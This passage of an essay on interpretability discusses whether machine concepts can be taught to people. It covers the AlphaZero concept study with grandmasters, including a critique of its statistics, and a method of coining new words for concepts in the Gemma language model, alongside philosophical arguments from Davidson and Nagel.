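This procedure produces many vectors, including some for ideas people already know and some that fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts they could teach to another network. For each concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfied the inequalities for v, and used them as puzzles. The student was the latest training copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

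Student networks that trained on a concept's puzzles learned to solve new puzzles for that concept faster than those that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also improved more on the random positions, so some of their advantage may have come from the concept puzzles being better training for chess in general.

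The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then measured how well k of these directions could reconstruct v:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

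Here the vectors uʰ come from human games and uᵃ from AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the best-fitting multipliers. A positive score means that the vectors from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept with less error than those from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The score measures how unusual a concept is in human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, rather than whether people know it. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could still count as novel.

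### Four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked through three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description of a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

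| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because their counts for the 13 concepts imply at least 0.3. The gain would be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still encouraging but much less secure.

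The bigger weakness is that the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison group. The researchers divided the puzzles at random and had only a few for each concept, so the second set might have been easier. The players might also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players at this level are less likely to be primed in this way because they already search for unobvious ideas. They call the result a proof of concept. A better test would teach some players one concept and others a different one, then test everybody on both. If each group improved mainly on the concept it had studied, a general habit of looking for strange moves couldn't explain the result.

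In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

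Each part of these plans is familiar to strong players, and only the combination is surprising. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, a person could use it before anyone could describe it properly. A concept can therefore be legible without being translated into words. We already accept this for people, since an apprentice can learn from a master's examples what neither can state as a rule.

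### New words for machine concepts

A concept without a name is awkward to discuss or combine with others. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people coin new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that they want machines to learn.

Hewitt and colleagues want new words partly because familiar ones mislead. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A new word should also have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and a word that applied to everything would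 convey no information.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between machine concepts and ours, because such systems succeed at things we don't yet know how to do. The evidence of convergence between networks might seem to suggest the opposite, that machine concepts will become more like ours as networks improve. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that we need new words for machine concepts. They accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but say it would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat its definition each time, and couldn't form "houseboat". Their case is therefore compatible with Davidson's, since it doesn't require any concept to be untranslatable in principle.

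To try out the idea, they add a new word w to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector that the model receives whenever the word appears. All the other weights stay frozen. Each training example has a prompt x containing the new word, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, and training minimises the average loss over these examples:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

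where E_w is the word's embedding and the loss L is low when the model favours the preferred answer. The word comes to mean, in effect, whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If nobody uses it, the model behaves exactly as before.

Two experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. When prompts used the ordinary word "ensure" to ask for long answers, Gemma never met the length requirement, but it often did when a new, trained word replaced "ensure". The other experiment trained a word for diversity and tested it in a game of guessing the correct whole number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the right number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, while random guessing reaches 69% after ten. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and it succeeded far more often.

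The third experiment aimed to convey a machine's concept to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, they got an effusive recipe. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training had never included the word with "not". Over 50 samples each, Gemma gave its "extremely good" answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" answers 3.2.

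The new word works in sentences that the training didn't cover, and people can use it to learn about Gemma's standards, for instance that Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores. But people can already describe a taste for rich language and a dislike of refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that a new word can make an unfamiliar concept understandable. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

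The method also needs a system that takes words as input. GQN's arm doesn't, but people could coin a word for something it encodes and teach each other the word with examples. Suppose the delivery robot's door unit fired at closed doors, parked trolleys and freshly mopped floors, but not at people standing in the way. Its engineers might call the things it fires at "snags", show new colleagues 20 photographs with snags and 20 without, and test whether those colleagues could predict the unit's response to new photographs. As with the grandmasters, the engineers would need a comparison group that studied photographs with no consistent pattern.

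### Before and after translation

When the new colleagues learn to recognise snags, nothing in the robot changes, just as AlphaZero's network didn't change while the grandmasters studied its moves. If the unit means something to the robot now, it already did before anyone could interpret it. Even Fenoglio, who holds that meaning requires a public practice, would have to accept that the unit already responded consistently to these places, because otherwise the engineers would have had nothing to teach.

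A successful translation is evidence of that consistency. If people learn from examples and then predict new cases correctly, the state probably follows a pattern that goes beyond those examples. But people may not have learned exactly the machine's concept, because they also use what they already know. A grandmaster draws on a lifetime of chess to solve each puzzle, and the decoder for the blind agents' memories may similarly have relied on information about what houses are usually like. Two people might agree about every snag they have seen and still disagree about whether a doorway with a sleeping dog in it counts as one. The more of these unusual cases people can predict, the more closely their concept is likely to match the machine's.

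Teaching people a concept does not show that the machine itself relies on the vector from which researchers extracted it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, tested the effect of strengthening concept vectors inside the network, but only for concepts that people had already labelled. The new concepts still need a test like the one on Othello-GPT, in which researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board.

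Failed attempts to teach a concept are harder to interpret. In the earlier version, Schut and colleagues describe one grandmaster who failed to learn one of the concepts. The test used four puzzles before the teaching and four after, so the failure could be bad luck. The examples might also have been poor, or the vector might not have represented a single concept. Or the player might have learned the concept with more time. The researchers chose world champions because people learn best what is just beyond their current abilities, and a concept just beyond a champion is probably far beyond an average player. A concept can therefore be called illegible only to particular people, given the teaching they have had so far.

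The student networks can help separate some of these explanations. If a second network learns from the examples and then solves new puzzles, the examples contain something learnable, even if no person can learn it. Davidson considered a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He objected that we would have to wonder how we knew that the Saturnian was translating at all. In chess, however, we can check what the student network has learned by counting how often it finds the teacher's move.

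If networks could reliably teach one another a concept that well-taught grandmasters repeatedly failed to learn, that would be the best evidence we could get of a machine concept beyond human reach. We would still be relying on the board and the rules, which we share with the networks, to recognise when a student network had succeeded. Nor would the evidence prove that people could never understand the concept, because somebody might later find a better way to teach it. Nagel may well be right that there are things we could never conceive of, but we could have good general reasons to believe this without ever being able to identify an example.
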